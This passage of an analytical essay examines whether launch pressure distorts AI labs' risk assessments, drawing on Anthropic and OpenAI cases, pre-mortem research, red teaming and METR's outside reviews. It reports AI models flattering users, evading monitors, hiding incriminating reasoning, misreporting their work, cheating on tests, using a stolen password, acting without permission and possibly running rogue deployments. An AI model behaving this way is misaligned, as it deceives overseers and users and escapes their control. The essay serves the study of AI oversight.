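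Karnofsky also has a stake in the argument. He had pushed for about a year to change the policy and led the work on the new version, which drops the implied commitment to pause, and he cites the pressure on risk assessment as one of his main reasons for the change. But the admission doesn't flatter his employer, and he accepts part of the blame for promoting the original design. His essay is good evidence that a senior person felt the pressure, though much weaker evidence of how much it changed the assessments' results.

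Karnofsky argues that consequences can corrupt an assessment, but he also credits the same policy with pushing Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) than it otherwise would have. That goal was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. A team that receives bad news can work towards an achievable requirement, but disputing the news becomes much more attractive when the only other response is to stop the company.

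### A survey of sixteen colleagues

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level AI researcher. But the model had done so well on most of the automated evaluations that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling this ability out. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes this finding from the model's system card, the lab's description of the model and its tests.

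According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement of the model's ability, and therefore of the risk, mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Estimates in the model's card of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100.

There are good reasons to ask the staff, since they use the model every day on the work in question and few outsiders could judge it as well. But their estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing protections but concluded that "the system for that has broken down". It added that every other company's system was worse.

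Nothing here shows that the employees slanted their answers. They had less reason to, because Anthropic had to produce a sabotage report either way. But if all 16 had leaned slightly towards release, their answers would have looked much the same.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Nine months earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty and applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. Its policy called for these protections once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy weapons of mass destruction. The company had not shown that Opus 4 could do this, but Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the standard also covers models for which the company has not ruled the ability out. The report describes the possibility of AI helping individuals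 to build and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial. Many departments had meanwhile worked on the protections. The core of these protections is a set of classifiers, AI filters that read the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked.

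This case suggests that the wish to launch did not always decide how Anthropic read an ambiguous finding. But the finding didn't prevent the launch, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the new protections on the day it announced them. That fits Karnofsky's view that people can face a finding more honestly when they have a manageable way to respond.

Anthropic gave itself more latitude in deciding what the protections needed to achieve. The policy required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged stricter readings, which would also cover unlikely routes or demand filters that never fail, but rejected them partly because the burden would be too great for the benefit. Its main analysis also left out attacks that needed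 only brief help from the model, though Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident about how likely such attacks were.

The test results needed similar judgement. In Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filters on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The challenge tested earlier filters. The ones Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might therefore be less robust. It also had newer tests, and its choices may all have been sound. But a lab can be strict about whether a threshold applies and lenient about the safeguards it then requires, so anyone looking for distortion has to examine both judgements.

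### Testing to a fixed date at OpenAI

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early trial of its Preparedness Framework. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Some of the people involved thought the process had failed. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that the week had been enough to complete the tests but was not a good way to work. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

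The complaint is that the testers had little chance to find anything the planned tests did not cover. A week may be enough to run prepared tests but not to follow up odd results, which risk identification depends on heavily. Everyone could also tell from the party invitation what answer the leadership expected. Nobody has shown that the testers hid a serious danger or that executives overruled a warning about one.

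In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened safety testing over several releases, giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. Testers had worked on GPT-4 for about six months before its release in 2023, and one of them told the paper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient.

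Both accounts may be accurate. Automated tests can repeat known questions much faster than people can, so a shorter schedule may not weaken that part of the testing, but it leaves too little time to discover questions that nobody had thought to ask. Separating risk discussion from deployment decisions would help only if it moved that search well before launch, and even then testers couldn't examine the final model until it existed.

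### When good metrics beat testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with an update the company was preparing for GPT-4o, and they spoke up. The update turned out to make the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained.

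OpenAI published its own account of the decision in early May. The standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy that could turn this impression into a score, so it weighed a vague concern against several favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

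This is the clearest case here of decision-makers overruling a doubt that testers had raised. There is no sign that the testers softened what they said, and more candour would have changed little unless somebody had given their impressions more weight or delayed the launch to investigate them. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. This ties discussion more closely to the decision instead of separating the two.

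### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In June 2024, the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in those tests, but later confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

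Two further disputes concern Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the records and found approval for only one of the three. Hagey also reported that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he said he had given no such advice.

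These stories came out of the fight over Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and people on both sides had reputations to defend. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the removal, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. No public evidence shows that the missing reviews would have uncovered a serious danger. If the accounts are right, part of the problem arose before any discussion of risk, when somebody decided that a review could wait or wasn't needed. People have a reason to avoid a board that can delay a release, and candour among its members doesn't help if they never see the model.

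### Astra and the summer of 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, although it could have asked for another month of tests before accepting the finding.

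OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful. Earlier that summer, AI agents taking one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The delay came from this gap in monitoring and does not seem to have been caused by a launch date. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the break-in.

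OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitors is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas in the sycophancy case OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite unclear doubts.

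On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser. In another test, it had found and used two more unknown flaws. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning.

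This counts against the idea that labs always play down findings that have heavy consequences, but the incentives were mixed. A Critical rating brings delays, but it also shows customers who defend networks that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Only days before, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on without slowing down. Investors might take OpenAI's pause as a sign of weakness or of responsibility, so it is hard to say which way commercial pressure pushed. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, OpenAI also still had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient while a release was waiting.

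When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to write incriminating things in the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI noted that most of this evidence came from tests in which people had pushed the model to hide, and that the model otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's leadership accepted the risk that its staff had found.

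Later that month, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The office agent that used a stolen password also acted without asking permission.

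News that OpenAI had cancelled a model release came one day before its annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Of all these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal findings can stop a launch even when risk discussion and deployment decisions are closely joined. Researchers working to a planned release date reported that a more capable model was less trustworthy, and the company gave up the release. Two things made this easier. The researchers had test results showing a decline from the previous model, which the testers of the sycophantic update had lacked. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and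 expected its future models to be even more capable, so it was giving up one model in a series, not its only product.

OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor but did not release one that was less honest, and outsiders still can't tell how it distinguished the two cases. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported it, and pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

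### How these cases became public

Each of these accounts came from a person or company with a reason to give it. Karnofsky was defending a new policy. The people who described rushed testing were unhappy about it, and the accounts of the Deployment Safety Board came largely from people who had left OpenAI or fought over its leadership. Former employees, including researchers OpenAI dismissed, can have more freedom to talk and more cause for resentment. OpenAI explained the sycophancy decision after users had seen the result.

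The companies themselves disclosed most of the examples of restraint. The first news of Astra's possible rating came from OpenAI, which gave it to Axios, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, since Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it after the *Journal* published the story. Companies also choose when to disclose. The BBC's report on the cancellation, reposted as *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026), mentions incidents involving OpenAI's models in June that became public only in late September.

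Leaks therefore tend to reveal failures and announcements tend to reveal good behaviour, so counting the two would not show how often either happens. The distortions the psychologists describe are the least likely to become public. If a tester decides that two strange sessions are not worth reporting, there is no memo to leak and no decision to announce. The absence of a proven example of a softened finding in these cases is therefore not very reassuring. Successes can be just as hard to see, because newspapers don't report on an engineer who raises a problem and fixes it within a few days.

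None of the cases has a comparison group either. OpenAI's researchers spoke up about GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody knows what else they would have said if no launch had been at stake. Anthropic's policy change comes closest to a natural experiment, since the same company now assesses risk with lighter consequences. But its models and tests keep changing, so a report of higher risk next year might only mean that the models had become more dangerous. A lab could learn more by giving the same session logs to two groups of staff and telling only one group that a release depended on their assessment.

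## Do pre-mortems bring out risks that ordinary planning misses?

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. Nobody has to show that the failure is likely, so people can raise unproven doubts, like the one OpenAI's testers had about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The team identifies risks during the exercise and assesses them later. The psychologist Gary Klein began using pre-mortems at his research company in the 1980s, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) introduced them to many managers.

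### Klein's procedure

Klein usually runs the exercise at the end of a project's first meeting, when everybody knows the plan and their own part in it. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. In a podcast interview for the New York Fed, Klein described doing this by gazing into an imaginary crystal ball that is never wrong, so the team has to explain the failure instead of arguing about whether it will happen. Each person then has two minutes to write down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally think it impolitic to mention. The leader reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a new one until all the reasons are on the whiteboard. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

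The exercise takes about twenty minutes. Some people complained that it worked too well on teams that were ready to start, so Klein added a second round in which each person writes down what they could do to prevent the problems on the board. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarises another version, from Klein's 2003 book. That version takes about an hour, and the team rereads its list every three or four months.

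Projects tend to be most harmonious at the start, as McKinsey's *Premortems* points out, and anyone who raises a problem then can seem disloyal. A leader can't change that by asking whether anybody sees a problem. Klein told the New York Fed that staff would be foolish to take such invitations at face value, because they know that speaking up can have repercussions. In a pre-mortem, everyone has to explain an imagined failure, so voicing doubts is part of the task. People compete to name a plausible cause that nobody else has thought of, and a good one makes them look experienced. The leader goes first to show that criticising the plan is safe.

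Klein describes a team that was preparing to supply algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had said nothing during a long opening meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

The rules also make it harder for a group to discuss only what everyone already knows, as the groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment tended to do. In a pre-mortem on the office agent, the first few speakers would use up the obvious reasons, so the tester would need to offer something else, and the password would be an easy choice.

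### What the 30 per cent refers to

People who recommend pre-mortems often cite a gain of 30 per cent. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Klein, the paper found that this increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

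Collins points out in *The premortem* that the paper doesn't support the word "correctly". Participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. A team that lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three new dangers, or it may have described an old one in three new ways. The result does give some support to Klein's infallible crystal ball, since treating the outcome as certain produced the longer lists.

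### Pre-mortems against other ways of checking a plan

Several later experiments measured confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students did a pre-mortem, while others listed the plan's pros and cons, listed only its cons, wrote a general critique, or served as a control group. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who judged a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed completely than among those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task.

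Lowering confidence in a plan is useful only if people were overconfident, and neither experiment tested whether the plans would have worked. In the flu experiment, confidence rose again once the students had suggested solutions, and it rose most among those who had done the pre-mortem, perhaps because theirs had fallen furthest. If a lab ends a pre-mortem with a list of fixes, its team could therefore go into a release decision feeling reassured before any of the fixes have been made.

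The best evidence on the quality of the risks comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan*, in which Gallop compared pre-mortems with brainstorming. The 101 participants were experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. They worked in teams of four to six, and each team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. They counted it as a quality risk if it scored above 70 on both.

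The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams found the dangers that had surprised the original planners, and the pre-mortem teams were better at this too. No other experiment here comes as close to testing whether a pre-mortem would have warned people about something that really happened. But 101 people make at most 25 teams of that size, and all the teams worked on the same scenario with nothing of their own at stake.

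An experiment with auditors gives some further support. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) studied 111 auditors from a large accounting firm, and that those who used a pre-mortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed. Looking for fraud resembles looking for dangers in an AI model because in both cases somebody may be trying to defeat the checks.

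Brainstorming is a fairly weak comparison, though. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the pre-mortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. Among 72 people evaluating their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people facing a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons depending on the method. A lab that already asks its staff to describe the worst outcome may gain less from a pre-mortem than the comparison with brainstorming suggests, but it could still hear about different problems.

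### Does a better list lead to fewer failures?

Only one of these experiments measured anything close to failure. *Premortem light* (2016), a project at the same university, tested 48 members of its officer-training corps on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Small teams used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. *Premortem light* reports that with the pre-mortem the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. Comparing each team with itself makes the result more convincing. But cadets on a challenge course learn within minutes whether their plan has worked, while a rare failure of an AI agent may take months to appear.

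A larger set of studies is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi (2021) with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with a total of 2,345 participants. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they did no more to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction. They also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck.

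These participants worked alone on small personal tasks, and a product team with engineers and a budget can do more about a problem than a basketball fan can. The shift in blame is still a concern for AI labs, because a team can list attackers, careless customers and reckless competitors without naming any fault in its own model or testing. A leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the team controls.

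Evidence from workplaces is very thin. Dickinson recounts that Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) studied 187 undergraduates in six classes and found that teams that did a pre-mortem got better at taking each other's perspectives over the term and acted to improve their results. Klein told the New York Fed that he had never seen a pre-mortem fail, meaning that people always get involved in the exercise. He added that he had not followed up what happened in organisations other than his own companies.

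### Can the exercise stop the project?

The business professor Dan Lovallo gives a different account of why people speak freely in a pre-mortem. In the McKinsey podcast *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, he describes the exercise as something a company does after deciding to go ahead with a project. It is meant to reduce the project's risks, not to reopen the decision. "That changes the incentives for people," he says. An engineer can describe a disaster without threatening anyone's project, because the project is going ahead anyway.

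If Lovallo is right, a pre-mortem works partly through separation by consequence, since participants can affect how the company carries out the plan but not whether it does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped popularize the method, expected much the same in practice. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes his guess that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted will generally lead to useful changes but won't cause anyone to abandon it. That is reasonable for a parking app, but some findings about an AI model ought to stop its release.

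A lab that made the pre-mortem part of its release review could lose some of the candour that made the exercise attractive. The National Weather Service's summary of Klein's view says that teams in ordinary reviews often analyse a plan's problems under a subtle message that nobody should find a "showstopper". Imagining failure may weaken that message, but it can't remove it if everyone knows that an alarming enough answer will cancel the launch. But people may think harder about a list that could change the decision than about one they expect a manager to file away.

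These experiments cannot show whether separating pre-mortems from decisions makes them more candid, because none varied whether the exercise fed into a real decision. There also seems to be no published trial comparing teams who knew their pre-mortem could stop a project with teams who knew it could not. The claim therefore rests on the opinions of experienced practitioners and on other research about incentives.

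Practitioners also disagree about who should be in charge. Klein wants the project leader to speak first, whereas Lovallo says that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. A lab could follow both by having a respected outsider run the session and asking the leader to offer the first criticism. The last step of Klein's procedure would still be a weakness, because the project manager reviews the list and decides what to do with it. Even if everyone was candid, the person most committed to the launch can then drop the awkward items.

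### An illustration before and after a launch date

AI developers do not seem to have published a record of a pre-mortem on a model release, so this example is invented. Suppose the team building the office agent holds one pre-mortem in February, before anyone has set a launch date, and another in June, a week before the agent goes to its first customer. The table shows what might come up each time.

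| Imagined cause of the disaster | February, with no launch date | June, a week before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a password that nobody gave it | Comes up as a guess about unintended access | Comes up with two sightings behind it, but as a story about customers who leave passwords in email |
| A stranger planted a password in an email | Comes up | May drop out, because the team would have to change how the agent reads email |
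| The agent had access to far more email than it needed | Comes up | Probably drops out, because the team would have to redesign the product |
| The monitoring software missed some attachments | Nobody knows about this yet | Comes up, because the team can block attachments for now |
| The customer was slow to reset a stolen password | Nobody knows who the customer will be | Comes up, because somebody can phone the customer |

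In June, the team finds it easiest to mention problems it can fix within a week. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic suggests a similar tendency on a larger scale. In this example, the item most likely to be dropped is also the most valuable. If the agent could read only the email it needed, it would find fewer stray passwords, and a stranger would have fewer places to plant one.

At the February meeting, the team is guessing about a model it has barely used. It can't know about the two sightings or the missed attachments, so an early pre-mortem can't replace a late one. Dickinson proposes repeating the exercise halfway through a project, based on a 1988 study by Connie Gersick that followed eight task forces. Those groups kept the habits of their first meeting until about the midpoint, when they became open to change, and then followed a new routine until the end. Eight groups are too few to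 settle when to hold the meeting, and Dickinson tried out the idea only by collecting comments from 14 executive MBA students. But if AI teams behave similarly, April would be a better time than June to suggest that the agent should read less email.

The team could also bring the February list to the June meeting, much as Klein advises teams to reread their lists every few months. Someone would then have to explain why the worry about email access was no longer on the board. The team may have solved the problem, found that it was never real, or just stopped mentioning it.

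## Do red teams and outside evaluators speak more freely than launch teams?

In a pre-mortem, the people criticising the project also want it to succeed. A lab can instead give the job to a red team, a group it assigns to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. Red team members have done their job well when they find a serious flaw. The lab can also bring in outsiders, who have no launch of their own to protect. But outsiders depend on the lab for access to the model, and often for permission to publish what they find.

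### Critics by appointment

The simplest appointed critic is a devil's advocate, someone who must argue against a plan even if they agree with it. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), Charles Schwenk combined the results of laboratory experiments on the method. People generally made better decisions when they received a critique of a recommended plan than when they received only an expert's recommendation. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

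An objection can be useful even if the person making it doesn't believe it, but sincere objections seem to work better. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a person who really disagreed with the majority with three kinds of appointed advocate, including one who openly held the view he had to argue. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group than any of the advocates. People may discount an objection when they know the speaker was asked to make it.

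Being appointed devil's advocate protects a speaker, since nobody can call him disloyal for doing his job, but it may also make his objections less persuasive. The tester who saw the office agent use an employee's password sincerely disagrees, and a manager who introduces him as the meeting's devil's advocate could weaken his warning. Both studies measured the effect on listeners, so they can't show whether an appointed critic says things he would otherwise have kept to himself.

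Armies have used red teams for much longer than AI labs have. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, describes how these teams fail. Some don't take the assignment seriously. Others are captured by the organisation they are supposed to challenge and lose their independence. A team can also be too far removed from the decision for anyone to need to listen to it, or have so little contact with the planners that they dismiss it as just another critic on the sidelines. A team that leaks its findings loses the trust of the people it advises.

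The board drew on experience and did not measure how common each failure was. Its judgements still suggest that a red team can sit so close to the planners that it starts to share their hopes, or so far away that it stops mattering to them.

### What outside testers agree to

AI companies use the term "red team" loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed published examples and found that the exercises differed in what the team attacked, who took part and which decisions the findings informed, and that their purpose was often vague. A tester's freedom to speak therefore depends mostly on the terms of the particular job.

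Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, some months before its release, and described the experience publicly a year later. By his account, OpenAI gave the testers little guidance. The first version he used would help with almost any request, however harmful, and he could easily get around the safeguards on a later one. He worried that the people in charge did not understand what they had built, so he spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not tried the model. OpenAI then removed him from the programme for discussing it with others.

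This is one man's account, and OpenAI had good reason to keep an unreleased model secret. But Labenz had no accepted way to reach the board, and he lost his access when he tried. He seems to have been more than willing to talk, so a lack of candour was not the problem.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. Independent evaluators apply their own methods to a particular ability, such as hacking. Methodology reviewers examine how OpenAI ran its own tests. Subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and answer a survey about how much it helped. OpenAI reserves the term "red teaming" for detailed attacks on its safeguards. An expert who spends a week trying to break the filter on biological weapons is unlikely to notice unrelated problems, such as the model using passwords without permission.

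OpenAI offers to pay all these assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish to check accuracy and protect secrets. Its sample contracts treat their own terms as confidential, along with anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model. One of the contracts lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if it concerns a publicly available version.

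Under that contract, an outside assessor is freer to speak once the model ships. If OpenAI cancels a release because of an assessor's warning, the assessor may need OpenAI's permission to describe that warning, at least for some time. An assessor who hopes to publish therefore has a small interest in the launch too.

OpenAI estimated the worst that an attacker could do by retraining gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others, which gives reviewers more reason to keep commenting.

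Lack of time is a more common complaint. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model, o1. METR found that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

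Testing just before release can come too late, even when evaluators have plenty of time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so nobody could have caught it by testing a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model runs. An outsider who sees only the model can't assess those controls.

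### Assessments without a launch date

Outside evaluators can examine the company instead of the model. METR published its first assessment of this kind on 19 May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whatever the companies are releasing at the time.

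METR asked a narrow question, whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm, and divided it into means, motive and opportunity. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its conclusions was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could reveal in the public report, but it could not change METR's conclusions. According to a METR post reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control" over the public report.

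Four companies helped an outsider reach this alarming conclusion. They may have found it easier to help because no product release depended on the result, and because the conclusion covered all four together without singling out one as the least prepared. The public might have learned more from a ranking, but the companies might have shared less if they had expected one.

METR has also published less flattering findings about a single company. In March 2026, one of its staff finished three weeks of red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported that this person had found several new vulnerabilities.

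### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer the best comparison between an outsider's judgement and a lab's, because both see much the same evidence. The reviews began with a 2025 pilot on the risk that a model might sabotage the company. Anthropic shared its drafts with METR, which asked for and received more evidence, in writing and in conversation. As a result, both Anthropic's report and METR's review were revised several times. The revisions probably made both more accurate, but a reader who sees only the final texts can't tell which points each side conceded.

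In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR found in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic agreed to changes, and in May METR (2026) published the original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match, and promised another review if the new text changed its opinion.

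The criticism improved the written argument but could not affect the release, because customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for about three months when METR published. METR was free to call the case weak partly because nobody would have to withdraw a product if the criticism was right.

Anthropic and METR next disagreed about how to describe the extent to which AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that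 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was true but imprecise in the way that Crawford and Sobel's model predicts, since "less than two" describes a speed-up of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97. But Anthropic's own staff had written the more candid version, and the detail disappeared between the private report and the public one. In this case, the staff who assessed the risk don't seem to have been the people who needed more freedom to speak.

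METR's verdict was also less reassuring than Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

By then METR was working as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to its staff, systems and documents. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.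 Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report says so at the top, as METR's agreement allowed. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That concern is reasonable, since rivals would be interested in how a lab doubled its pace. METR also admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR on the points where experts could most easily disagree.

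### OpenAI's November pilot

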